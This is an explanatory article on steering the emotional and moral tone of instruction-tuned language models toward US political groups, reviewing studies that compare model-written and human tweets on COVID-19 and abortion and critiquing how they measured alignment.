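# Steering the emotional and moral tone of instruction-tuned language models, and the mismatch that remains

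## What it means to steer a model's emotional and moral tone

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Like any writing, its output has a tone. A paragraph about a hospital closure can sound angry or resigned, and it can dwell on the patients who will suffer or on the promise that the government broke. Steering is any intervention meant to move a model's output toward a chosen profile. The profile can be the tone of a group, such as how a political party's supporters write about a subject that divides them from their opponents. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's steerability as the degree to which people can align it along a particular dimension, and contrasts this with the older aim of one acceptable behaviour for everybody.

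### From base model to instruction-tuned model

Developers build instruction-tuned models in stages. They first train a model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages. After the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because that extends the pattern, while an instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

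Turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one takes more training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, which Lambert treats as the standard one. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the researchers trained the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers would score higher with the reward model.

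The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance of being preferred. The formula doesn't specify what makes an answer good, so if the contractors like warm answers, the training makes the model warmer.

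Lambert illustrates tone with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warm one acknowledges that the situation is stressful before offering much the same advice. Lambert credits human feedback with the warm and engaging manner that people now expect of chatbots. So an instruction-tuned model already has a tone before anyone steers it, and that tone comes from particular people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

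People can steer an instruction-tuned model by telling it what they want. Developers can put a line such as "respond in the style of a pirate" into a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation, and the model will answer in that style. A base model treats the same line as text to continue. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

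Researchers prompt base models and instruction-tuned models differently. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the tone of tweets written by models and by people. The researchers gave base models an opening that introduced a tweet from a liberal or conservative standpoint, and told instruction-tuned models to write one. The instructions had far more effect than the openings, though He, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that poor prompts may have reduced the effect on the base models.

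### Affect and the five moral foundations

He et al. use *affect* to mean the emotions and moral sentiments that a text expresses. The term describes the text, so an angry tweet has angry affect whether a person or a language model wrote it, and whether or not the writer felt anything.

A common scheme for classifying moral sentiments comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which a team of psychologists, chiefly Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, developed to explain why moral codes differ so much between cultures yet share recurring themes. They originally proposed five basic concerns. The example sentences in the table adapt items that researchers have shown to annotators or survey respondents. Four come from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), and the one for authority comes from *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*.

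| Foundation | Concern | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering, and who prevents or causes it | "It's mean to tell people that someone else is better looking." |
| Fairness | Justice, rights and cheating | "Copying another student's exam answers is wrong." |
| Loyalty | Duties to family, team or nation | "A cheerleader shouldn't boo her own side." |
| Authority | Respect for tradition and legitimate superiors | "An employee shouldn't run down all the boss's ideas in front of others." |
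| Purity (or sanctity) | Disgust and contamination, of body or spirit | "Peeing in a public pool is disgusting." |

Each foundation has a positive and a negative side. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), a set of 16,123 Reddit comments that trained annotators labeled for moral sentiment, pairs care with harm, loyalty with betrayal and so on. A writer who praises a nurse's kindness and a writer who condemns a guard's cruelty both draw on care. A comment often carries several foundations, and many comments carry none. Trager and colleagues also follow a later revision of the theory that splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit), while He and colleagues keep the older five foundations.

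The theory is descriptive. Its developers argue that people's judgements draw on concerns such as deference and purity, in proportions that differ from person to person, but not that these concerns are good. Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) that, across four studies, liberals relied on care and fairness more than on the other three foundations, while conservatives used all five more evenly. A political group therefore has something like a moral profile, which a model's writing can match more or less closely.

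### Same stance, different feeling

Most earlier work on which people language models resemble dealt with opinions. Positional alignment is how closely a model's stated opinions match those of a human group. Affective alignment is how closely the affect of a model's texts matches that of texts a human group wrote on the same topics.

He and colleagues show the difference with two messages in favour of wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. One presents mask-wearing as a source of pride and a way to show love and respect for one's neighbours. The other mourns the deaths and ruined plans in places where people didn't wear masks, and pleads with readers not to make things worse. A pollster would record the same answer from both writers, although one message is warm and the other full of grief. Two people on opposite sides of the mask question can also be equally furious. A model could give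 a party's typical answer to every poll question and still sound nothing like the party's supporters.

It is less certain whether readers would care. Cohen's *Not Feeling It*, a news item from the institute where He did the research, quotes He as saying that a fitting emotional tone builds trust and makes AI-generated text easier to accept. That may be true, but the study compared texts with each other and did not test anyone's reactions.

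In research on affect, *misalignment* means a statistical mismatch between the tone of a model's texts and the tone of a group's. Much writing about AI instead uses the word for a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, perhaps dangerous ones. A model that writes cheerfully about something that makes most people angry is misaligned with those people in the statistical sense, but may do no harm. A model that reproduces a hateful group's tone is aligned with that group, though this is undesirable. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) make the same point about opinions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Alignment in their sense depends on whom one measures against, so a close match with racist views is not a desirable goal, and a single set of answers on abortion cannot match both Democrats and Republicans. He and colleagues similarly note that by *bias* they mean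 a systematic statistical tendency rather than prejudice.

### Four kinds of steering

A persona prompt instructs the model to write or answer as a described person or group member, such as a conservative tweeting about abortion. It does not change the model itself. Researchers also use persona prompts to make models stand in for human users. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examines this use.

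A user can show the model how a group's members write rather than describe the group. The user can paste samples into the prompt or have a search system fetch relevant posts and add them. The model then produces similar text. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and base models have it too.

Developers can train an existing model further, either on the group's own writing or with a reward model that reflects the group's preferences. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the new tone doesn't require instructions in the prompt.

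In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction, the steering vector, to a model's activations while it generates text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to each token. The model's parameters stay the same. *PERSONA* (2026) applies this method to personality, and *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) applies it to affect.

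### Three claims about steering

A claim that steering works can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

Suppose a town plans to close its library, and residents write to the council. Of every 100 letters, 40 are angry. A model given only the topic writes 5 angry letters in 100. Someone then adds a persona prompt telling it to write as a resident of the town.

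The weakest claim is that steering changes the output. To establish it, we only need a reliable difference between letters written with the prompt and letters written without it. The claim would be true if the number of angry letters rose to 15, but also if it fell to zero because the model wrote fond memories of story hour instead.

A stronger claim is that steering moves the output toward the target. This claim holds at 15 angry letters, where the distance from the residents shrinks from 35 to 25, but it fails at zero and at 90. The failure at 90 is easy to miss because the letters did become angrier, as they should have. However, the model overshot the residents' number and is now 50 letters away from it instead of 35.

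The strongest claim is that the steered output matches the target. If the target is 40 angry letters, 15 would not match it. An output with 38 would match on anger, though the letters might still contain too little sadness or too much about tradition. An exact match is too much to require, since two batches of letters from real residents would also differ a little. The claim therefore needs a threshold for how close is close enough, and a loose threshold can make a failure count as a success.

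He et al. ask separately whether steering has an effect, whether it improves alignment, and whether it produces strong alignment. They count steering as ineffective if a model ends up equally close to a group whether it is prompted with a liberal or a conservative persona.

### Where the question came from

The question of what steering leaves uncorrected goes back to a 2023 study of the opinions that models express. Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer. They could then compare a model's distribution of answers to each question with a group's.

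They compared the two with the Wasserstein distance W, the least amount of "work" that turns one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability by one step along the answer scale costs 1. For a question with N answer options,

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

and they averaged this over the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Say that everyone in a group picks "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount", one step away, scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and a model that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0.

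Without a persona prompt, all nine models' answers were further from those of the US public as a whole than any of the 60 groups' answers were. Most models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. Training on human feedback had not improved the match. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for agreement with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, while the base model davinci scored 0.774 and 0.773. Text-davinci-003 also typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, whereas people within real groups give different answers.

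Santurkar and colleagues then steered the models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, using three styles of persona prompt: an earlier survey answer that revealed the group, a short biographical statement, and a direct instruction to pretend. For each question they counted only the style that worked best, which makes steering look more effective. Even so, the gains were modest. Most models came somewhat closer to the groups but still did not match them. Alignment usually rose by a similar factor for every group, so a model that had matched some groups better than others still did.

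Santurkar et al. had models pick options from a list and left open whether their results would carry over to free text. A year later, He et al. studied affect in free text by having 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion and comparing these with tweets by liberals and conservatives. Persona prompts brought most instruction-tuned models closer to the target group's affect but left a clear mismatch. Both studies tested models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 era, several generations behind those of 2026, so their figures describe those older models.

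## Measuring how far a model's affect is from a group's

He et al. compared people's tweets with models' tweets by running both through automatic classifiers and summarising the result in one score between 0 and 1. Each step, from collecting the tweets to computing the score, can make a model's affect look further from the group's than it is, or closer.

### The people's tweets and the models' tweets

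The COVID-19 dataset contains 9 million tweets, drawn from 270 million that 2.1 million users posted between January 2020 and December 2021. The researchers kept only original tweets, not retweets or quotes, from US users whose politics they could estimate, on five issues that had divided the public: the origins of the virus, lockdowns, masks, schooling and vaccines. The abortion dataset contains about 12 million tweets that roughly a million US users posted between January 2022 and January 2023. During that period, the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion nationally.

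He and colleagues inferred each user's ideology from the news sites the user linked to, using bias ratings from Media Bias-Fact Check. Someone who shared mostly left-leaning outlets counts as a liberal. The two groups therefore include only people who post links to news, who may be more partisan than liberals and conservatives in general. The unit of analysis is the tweet, so someone who posts fifty times counts fifty times as much as someone who posts once.

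To find narrower topics, the researchers gathered keywords for each issue from Wikipedia, had GPT-4 cluster them, and checked the clusters by hand. This gave 26 COVID-19 topics, such as "mask mandates and policies", and 24 abortion topics, such as "parental consent in abortion decisions". They used only topics with at least 1,000 tweets from each side. By their own counts, this excludes two topics from each dataset. Liberals wrote more tweets on nearly all the remaining topics. On mask mandates, for example, they wrote about 324,000 and conservatives about 78,000. Two of the abortion topics, both about alternatives such as adoption, have identical tweet counts for both sides. They probably contain the same tweets, which would then count twice in the final average.

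Each model then wrote 2,000 tweets per topic. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change what a model writes, so the researchers wrote ten versions of each kind of prompt and picked one at random for each tweet. One neutral prompt was "Draft a tweet discussing [topic]." For the same reason, the persona prompts used both "liberal" and "Democrat", and both "conservative" and "Republican".

### From tweets to scores

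A classifier is a program that learns to label texts from human-labeled examples. For emotions, He and colleagues used SpanEmo, which gives each tweet a confidence score for each of eleven emotions: joy, love, optimism, trust, anticipation, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and pessimism. For moral sentiments, they used DAMF, which has ten categories because it scores the positive and negative sides of each moral foundation separately.

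Researchers usually report a classifier's quality as an F1 score. Precision is the share of the tweets labeled angry that really are angry, and recall is the share of the angry tweets that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. *SpanEmo* (2021) reports an F1 of 0.713 on a standard set of labeled tweets when decisions on all emotions are pooled, so that common emotions dominate, and 0.578 when F1 is computed for each emotion and then averaged. The classifier is therefore weaker on the rarer emotions. He and colleagues also cite a check on abortion tweets in which SpanEmo's accuracy averaged more than 0.9, but high accuracy is easy to get for a rare emotion. If 5 tweets in 100 express fear, a classifier that never finds fear is right 95 percent of the time.

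For DAMF, they cite an F1 of 0.71 on labeled COVID-19 tweets. The classifier's developers, Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), report harder tests in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*. They trained DAMF on some collections of text and tested it on another from which it had seen no labels. The best F1 in these tests was 0.61 on COVID-19 tweets and 0.40 on tweets by members of Congress. In an extreme case, after training on COVID-19 tweets alone, DAMF found 97 percent of the Congress tweets that appealed to authority, but its precision was only 0.12. That precision implies that it gave the authority label to nearly 300 of the 370 test tweets, when only 36 appealed to authority.

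He and colleagues used a version of DAMF trained on several kinds of tweets, including COVID-19 tweets, so the low figures are too pessimistic for the tweets written by people in their study. The figures may be a better guide to the models' tweets, because people wrote all of DAMF's training texts.

The comparison requires turning the scores into distributions, meaning shares that add up to one, and this step is the least clear part of the method. The paper describes it in one sentence: "We average scores over all tweets with that emotion." Read literally, this means averaging only over the tweets that express the emotion, so a group with 5 angry tweets in 100 could get the same value for anger as a group with 40. Averaging over all the tweets instead would make the value rise with the number of angry tweets, as a measure of a group's tone should. The researchers also don't say how they scaled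 the averages to add up to one, but presumably they divided each by the total.

### The formula

Suppose P is the distribution of emotions in a group's tweets on a topic and Q the distribution in a model's tweets. Let M be the average of the two, so that M(i) = (P(i) + Q(i)) / 2 for each emotion i. The divergence of P from M is

D(P, M) = Σ P(i) × log₂(P(i) / M(i)),

where Σ means adding up over all emotions. It is zero if P and M are the same and grows as they differ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of D(P, M) and D(Q, M), and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. With base-2 logarithms the distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no emotion in common. For n topics,

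alignment = (1/n) × Σ (1 − Jensen-Shannon distance on the topic).

This average weights every topic equally, however many tweets people wrote on it. He and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, but they say that scores lie between 0 and 1, which fits base 2. Natural logarithms would make every distance about 17 percent smaller without changing how the models rank on any one topic.

The following invented example has only three emotions. Of the target group's tweets, 50% express anger, 20% optimism and 30% fear. A default model writes mostly optimistic tweets. A persona prompt makes its tweets angrier and more fearful. The last row shows the target group's political rivals.

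| Writer | Anger | Optimism | Fear | Alignment with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Default model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Steered model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Rival group | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.89 |

For the default model, M is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The target's divergence from M is 0.280 and the model's is 0.284. Their average is 0.282 and its square root is 0.531, which gives an alignment of 0.47. The persona prompt closes about half the gap. However, the steered model is still further from the target group than the group's opponents are, the pattern He et al. report for most of the instruction-tuned models.

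The square root matters when comparing studies, because researchers use the abbreviation JSD for both the distance and the divergence. Without the root, the default model in the example would score 0.72 and the steered one 0.93, so both would look like much better matches.

### Weighting by related emotions

The plain formula treats all emotions as equally different. If a group writes with joy, a model that writes with love counts as just as far off as one that writes with anger. To correct this, He et al. used Robert Plutchik's wheel, which arranges eight basic emotions in a circle with opposites facing each other. They placed love, optimism and pessimism between their neighbours on the wheel. The closeness of two emotions is 1 minus the angle between them as a fraction of 180 degrees, so joy and love score 0.875 and joy and sadness score 0. They then replaced each emotion's share with a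 sum of all the emotions' shares, weighted by closeness to that emotion.

The weighting brings the scores closer together. In the example, if the weighted shares are scaled to add up to one again, the default model's alignment rises from 0.47 to 0.92, the steered model's from 0.73 to 0.96 and the rival group's from 0.89 to 0.97. The order stays the same, but a mismatch that looked large now looks small. Moral foundations have no comparable wheel, so the researchers left the moral scores unweighted, and a moral score of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing as an emotional score of 0.7. This difference may be part of the reason why the charts published by He and colleagues start the scale for moral alignment at 0.3 and the scale for emotions at 0.6 or 0.7.

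Oddly, the measure treats anger as closer to optimism than to fear or sadness. Anger is opposite fear on the wheel, so their closeness is 0, while anger scores 0.5 with sadness and 0.625 with optimism. If a group writes only angry tweets, and the same three emotions are the only ones, a model that writes only optimistic tweets gets an alignment of 0.63, and one that writes only fearful tweets gets 0.18. Most readers would probably consider fear closer to anger than optimism is, at least in tweets about a pandemic. This matters because He et al. saw too much optimism and too little anger when they looked closely at two models' tweets about mask mandates, and the weighting makes that failure look milder.

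### The partisan baseline

It's hard to say whether 0.96 is good without something to compare it with. He et al. acknowledge that there is no obvious exact threshold for strong alignment, so they use a partisan baseline, which is the alignment between liberals' and conservatives' own tweets on the same topics. They reason that American liberals and conservatives are very far apart, so a model that is further from liberals than conservatives are can't be a good match for liberals. Nearly all the models scored below this baseline, with or without a persona prompt.

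Liberals and conservatives on Twitter have more in common than being human. They wrote on the same platform, in the same months and about the same events. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (Rao, Wang and Lerman, 2025) studies nearly 10 million abortion tweets from 2022 and describes how the leak of the Supreme Court's draft opinion that May inflamed both sides. A model told to write a tweet about abortion rights gets no date and no news. People also mostly tweet about abortion because something has moved them to, whereas the model writes because it is prompted. Its tweets might be calmer than either side's for these reasons alone.

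Suppose 50 percent of conservatives' tweets on some topic are angry and 40 percent of liberals' are. A model writes 30 percent angry tweets as a conservative and 20 percent as a liberal. It reproduces the 10-point difference between the sides exactly, but it is 20 points from each side, further than they are from each other. This would be a failure for somebody who wants text that passes for real tweets, but less so for somebody who wants to know whether the model has learned how the two parties differ in feeling.

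The baseline can also be too easy to beat on topics where liberals and conservatives differ greatly in tone, because a model that imitates liberals poorly can still be closer to them than conservatives are.

Another comparison that would help separate these possibilities is to split a group's users at random into two halves and compute the alignment between them, which shows how high a score can realistically go. Chance differences between the halves would keep this score below 1. If each tweet in the invented example expresses one emotion, two random samples of 100 tweets from the target group would have an average alignment of about 0.92 without the Plutchik weighting, and samples of 1,000 would reach about 0.98. The split should be by user rather than by tweet so that the same prolific person doesn't appear in both halves.

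Another control is to ask people to do the model's task. Researchers could give liberals the persona prompt, have them write tweets as conservatives, and compare these with conservatives' real tweets. If people scored 0.75 and a model scored 0.73, the remaining gap would reflect the difficulty of imitating on demand more than a limitation of language models. A third group could write on the topic as themselves, with no news to react to, which would isolate the effect of writing on request. He et al. report none of these controls. Their results show that most models fall below the baseline, but not how much of the shortfall comes from differences in political feeling.

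A group's average affect also hides differences among its members. Rao and colleagues found that in the 2022 abortion debate, men expressed more anger and disgust, and women more fear, sadness and optimism. In more conservative states, men who opposed abortion sounded more joyful and optimistic, while women who supported abortion rights sounded sadder and angrier. A model that matched the affect of the typical conservative woman in Texas would score poorly against conservatives as a whole if most conservative tweets came from men.

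### When the classifier makes mistakes

He et al. acknowledge that their classifiers are imperfect, but argue that the errors should largely cancel because they apply the same classifier to people's and models' tweets and look only at the difference.

If each tweet has a single label and the classifier's mistakes depend only on the emotion in a tweet, not on who wrote it, those mistakes cannot increase the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two emotion distributions. For example, the classifier might mislabel one angry tweet in five as sad, whoever the author is, which would blur both distributions in the same way. The true mismatch would then be at least as large as the measured one, which would strengthen the conclusion that a mismatch remains.

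But the condition may not hold, because SpanEmo was trained on people's tweets, where anger often comes with swearing, capital letters and sarcasm. If a model expresses the same anger in tidy sentences, the classifier may miss it. Suppose the tweets of the steered model in the table actually match the target group perfectly. If the classifier labeled 40 percent of the model's angry tweets and a third of its fearful tweets as optimistic, but made no mistakes on people's tweets, the measured shares would be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The alignment would then be 0.73, and classifier errors would account for the entire gap. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

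There is some evidence that emotion classifiers work differently on people's texts and models' texts. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each write 1,000 English tweets for each of ten emotions. Classifiers trained on people's texts did poorly on the models' tweets, and classifiers trained on the models' tweets did poorly on people's texts. Alsadhan takes this as a sign that models encode emotion differently from people.

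The poor transfer probably has several causes, and a difference between human and machine expression is only one of them. Each model-written tweet was labeled with the emotion the prompt had requested, so if a model asked for disgust produced mild annoyance instead, a classifier that answered "annoyance" would be right but marked wrong. The prompts also banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, which people often include and which give a classifier a clue. The human-written texts came from several older collections with their own labels, and classifiers lose accuracy when applied to a new collection even if people wrote all the texts, as the tests of DAMF on tweets by members of Congress showed.

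Other recent studies show how large classifier errors can be even without such a difference. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction by language models, used a classifier with 28 emotion labels. On a test set of literary prose, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.91 (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But its F1 for anger was 0.32, and it identified none of the 12 passages labeled as grief. The study reduces the problem by merging the labels into broader families for its main analyses. The classifier that scored steered text in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) had a reported accuracy of 66 percent, where guessing would give about 14. With errors of this size, a classifier could plausibly mislabel 40 percent of a model's angry tweets, though this would create a false gap only if errors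 were much rarer on people's tweets.

Classifier error rates can also differ between groups of people. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) compared error rates on men's and women's posts. The error rate was significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment (positive or negative), and in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and individual emotion. If men write a larger share of one party's tweets, some of the measured difference between the parties may be classifier error, which would make the partisan baseline inaccurate too.

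He et al. suggest that future studies could use the language models themselves to judge affect, since SpanEmo and DAMF build on BERT, a much smaller and older model. A larger model might recognise subtler expressions of emotion. But a model that judges its own tweets may detect the intended anger even when human readers don't. The language models tested on men's and women's posts also made more errors on men's.

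A more direct remedy is to have people label a few hundred tweets from each source without knowing which ones a model wrote. Researchers could then estimate the classifier's error rates separately for human and model tweets and correct both distributions before computing the distance. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* does part of this by collecting human ratings of steered text alongside the automatic scores.

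## Steering by naming a political group

The simplest way to steer a model toward a political group's tone is to put the group's name in the prompt. He et al. ran the first systematic test of whether this works for affect. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Twelve of their 36 models were instruction-tuned, including GPT-3.5, two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, and smaller open models such as Vicuna, Dolly and Flan-T5. They counted the other 24 as base models, although Meta had tuned one of them, OPT-IML, on instructions. The paper presents its main results as plots, which show the direction of a change more clearly than its size.

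### Tone without a persona prompt

With neutral prompts, nearly all 36 models fell below the partisan baseline, which is the alignment between liberals' and conservatives' tweets. The pattern was similar for emotions and moral sentiments. GPT-3.5, which the researchers single out as a sophisticated model, matched people less closely than the base models did.

He and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's complexity may have amplified the mismatch. This is hard to assess because GPT-3.5 differs from most of the other models in size, training text and developer. They also suggest that base models lack the capacity to learn affect from pretraining, but the prompts may be a better explanation. Base models received openings such as "A recent tweet on [topic] highlighted:" and "Discussing [topic] in a tweet, it's noted:". These read like a news report about a tweet, and a base model continues a text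 in the same style. A continuation in a journalist's flat tone might predict the next words very well but still score badly against real tweets.

The researchers also checked for representational imbalance, meaning that a model is closer to one side than to the other. On COVID-19, all 36 models were closer to liberals, each by a statistically significant margin. On abortion, some models were slightly closer to liberals and others to conservatives, but none of these differences were statistically significant.

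He and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. The pandemic was new and much of the discussion about it took place on social media, where liberal views dominate, so the models would have absorbed more of the liberals' tone. People have argued about abortion for decades and in many places besides social media, so the training data probably represent both sides more evenly.

This explanation fits some of the models badly. The seven Pythia models were trained on a text collection that the research group EleutherAI finished by the end of 2020, before most people could get a COVID-19 vaccine. Seven of the topics concern vaccines, yet the Pythia models lean liberal like all the other models.

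The human tweets may be the reason that 36 such different models all lean the same way. If, for example, 40 percent of liberals' pandemic tweets and 50 percent of conservatives' were angry, any text with little anger would be closer to the liberals' tweets, even if it had nothing to do with politics. A liberal tendency in this sense doesn't imply that the model took liberal positions or had read more liberal tweets. The 36 results also aren't independent, since the researchers compared every model with the same human tweets.

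The result on abortion doesn't establish balance either, because a model might sound more like liberals on maternal health and more like conservatives on fetal rights, and these leans would cancel out in an average over all the topics.

### What the labels changed

A typical persona prompt for the instruction-tuned models was "Compose a tweet about [topic] from a liberal/conservative viewpoint", using only one of the two labels. Base models received openings such as "Here's a tweet regarding [topic] from a liberal/conservative standpoint:".

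Some of the wordings are instructions to imagine being a Democrat or a Republican, but three of the ten used for instruction-tuned models are requests for a tweet that expresses the party's or side's "values", "ideals" or "principles". Those three sound like requests for a campaign leaflet, which is usually more uplifting than what a party's voters post when they're annoyed. The researchers mixed the ten wordings and don't report results for each, so it is unclear how much this difference mattered.

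Almost no base model distinguished the labels, but a later study suggests that richer prompts might have helped. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) gave base models long backstories of invented people and compared the models' survey answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. For Mistral-Small, the distance from Democrats' answers was 0.080 with backstories and 0.174 with a simpler question-and-answer prompt (0 is a perfect match). For Republicans, the distances were 0.136 and 0.215. The study measured opinions rather than emotions, but its results show that base models can respond to a political identity if the prompt describes it at length.

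Most of the instruction-tuned models distinguished the labels, which He et al. attribute to the combination of instruction tuning and human feedback. But as far as their developers have disclosed, only GPT-3.5 and the two Llama 2 chat models were trained directly on human preferences. Some of the others, such as Vicuna, were trained on ChatGPT's answers. Models therefore seem able to respond to the labels without direct training on human preferences.

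A model can respond to a political label without moving closer to the group it names. With a persona prompt, 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models came closer to the target group's emotions on COVID-19, and four did not. Among the eight, either label brought the model closer to both groups, and "conservative" had a larger effect than "liberal". The researchers report that conservative prompts improved the match with liberals as well as with conservatives, so the "conservative" label might have worked better than "liberal" for making one of these models sound like a liberal on COVID-19.

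Nearly all the models were still below the partisan baseline, so they had plenty of room to improve, and the conservative prompts produced some improvement. This weakens He and colleagues' suggestion that liberal prompts achieved less because the models were already closer to liberals and had little room to improve.

On abortion, most instruction-tuned models also moved closer to the target, but the shifts were smaller and some models hardly moved. On both issues, nearly all the steered models stayed below the partisan baseline, and GPT-3.5 was still the furthest from both groups. The liberal lean on COVID-19 barely changed. Even when prompted to write as a conservative, all 12 models sounded more like liberals than like conservatives.

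### The tweets about mask mandates

He and colleagues looked at the emotions and moral sentiments in tweets about "COVID-19 mask mandates and policies" to see what the gap consisted of. They compared both groups of people with two models, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 2 chat model.

With a neutral or a liberal prompt, both models expressed much less anger and disgust than people did, and much more optimism. In their moral sentiments, the models appealed more to care and loyalty, while people talked more about harm and about subversion, the negative side of authority. Among the paper's sample tweets, one from a model reads "Wearing a mask is a simple and effective way to protect yourself and others," and one from a person begins "This is ridiculous. What if I can't afford them."

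Models given a liberal prompt wrote much more cheerfully than the liberals whose tweets they were supposed to imitate. This comparison matters most because it tests whether the models merely write as polite liberals. If they did, the liberal prompt should have brought them close to real liberals.

The models' responses also concentrated on fewer emotions and moral concerns than people's did. A distribution over eleven emotions is narrow if most of it falls on one or two, such as optimism. Conservative prompts widened the models' distribution and shifted some of it from positive to negative emotions, making it more like those of both human groups. This probably explains much of the odd pattern in the scores, since both groups expressed plenty of anger and the models' responses expressed little without the "conservative" label.

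He and colleagues see this as an implicit bias in the models, which associate conservatives with negative affect. That association could also be partly accurate, if conservatives' tweets about mask mandates really were more negative. The error is clearer for liberals, because the liberal label did not produce the anger that real liberals expressed.

The researchers suspect that developers train models to be relentlessly optimistic. Their close analysis can't test this because it covered only two models, both trained on human preferences. It doesn't show whether Dolly or Flan-T5, which had no such training, made the same mistake.

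### Imitation or a change of subject

He and colleagues argue that either label helps with both groups because a word such as "liberal" or "conservative" marks the subject as political, which leads the model to adopt a political tone. A request for a tweet about masks could produce health advice, but specifying that the tweet is by a liberal or a conservative produces an argument, which is closer to what either side really tweets.

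If they are right, part of the gain comes from writing about the right subject rather than from imitating the group. To see how far this could go, suppose that the only thing that varies is the number of angry tweets per 100, with liberals writing 40 and conservatives 50.

| Label in the prompt | Model's angry tweets | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 35 | 45 |
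| "Liberal" | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| "Conservative" | 25 | 15 | 25 |

Here, too, either label brings the model closer to both groups, and the conservative label does so more. The model stays 10 tweets closer to liberals throughout, and it never gets as close to either group as the two groups are to each other. So the main pattern on COVID-19 could arise if the labels only made the model's output angrier, and "conservative" did so more than "liberal". That would require very little information about how either group feels about masks.

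The example is simpler than the real data, which have eleven emotions, and the models may have learned more than this. But we can't tell from the scores for the match with the target group, because they rise in either case. A better test is whether each label moves the model toward its own group more than toward the other. On COVID-19 there is little sign of this, because the lean toward liberals barely changed with either label.

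He and colleagues suggest that the labels did less on abortion because the models' responses to a long and deeply polarised debate are more entrenched. The topics themselves may also explain the difference. Many of the abortion topics have names that clearly refer to a political dispute, such as "pro-choice movement", "anti-abortion arguments" and "abortion legal and political debate", so a neutral prompt already contains much of the cue that a party label would add. The COVID-19 topics include "mask sanitization and maintenance" and "early childhood and kindergarten education", which could easily produce household tips without a label. If the labels help by making the model treat a topic as political, they should matter most on topics like these. The researchers could check this by reporting the gain for each topic.

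The study has no prompt that mentions politics without naming a side, such as a request for a tweet by "someone with strong political views." Researchers could compare tweets from such a prompt with the tweets for the two labels. If the prompt brought a model as close to conservatives as the conservative label did, the label would have added nothing about conservatives in particular.

### Other models, countries and platforms

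The study covers two American controversies on one platform, and its persona prompts consist of little more than a one-word label, which leaves out a person's age, region and religion, and how strongly they hold their views. The label may also mean something different in other countries. In much of Europe, a "liberal" favours free markets. He et al. acknowledge that their data are too narrow to represent people in general, and that the models' default tone might match some group they didn't test.

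No one seems to have directly replicated the comparison of tweets on the same topics, whether with models from 2025 and 2026, in another country or with other groups. Several later studies address related questions.

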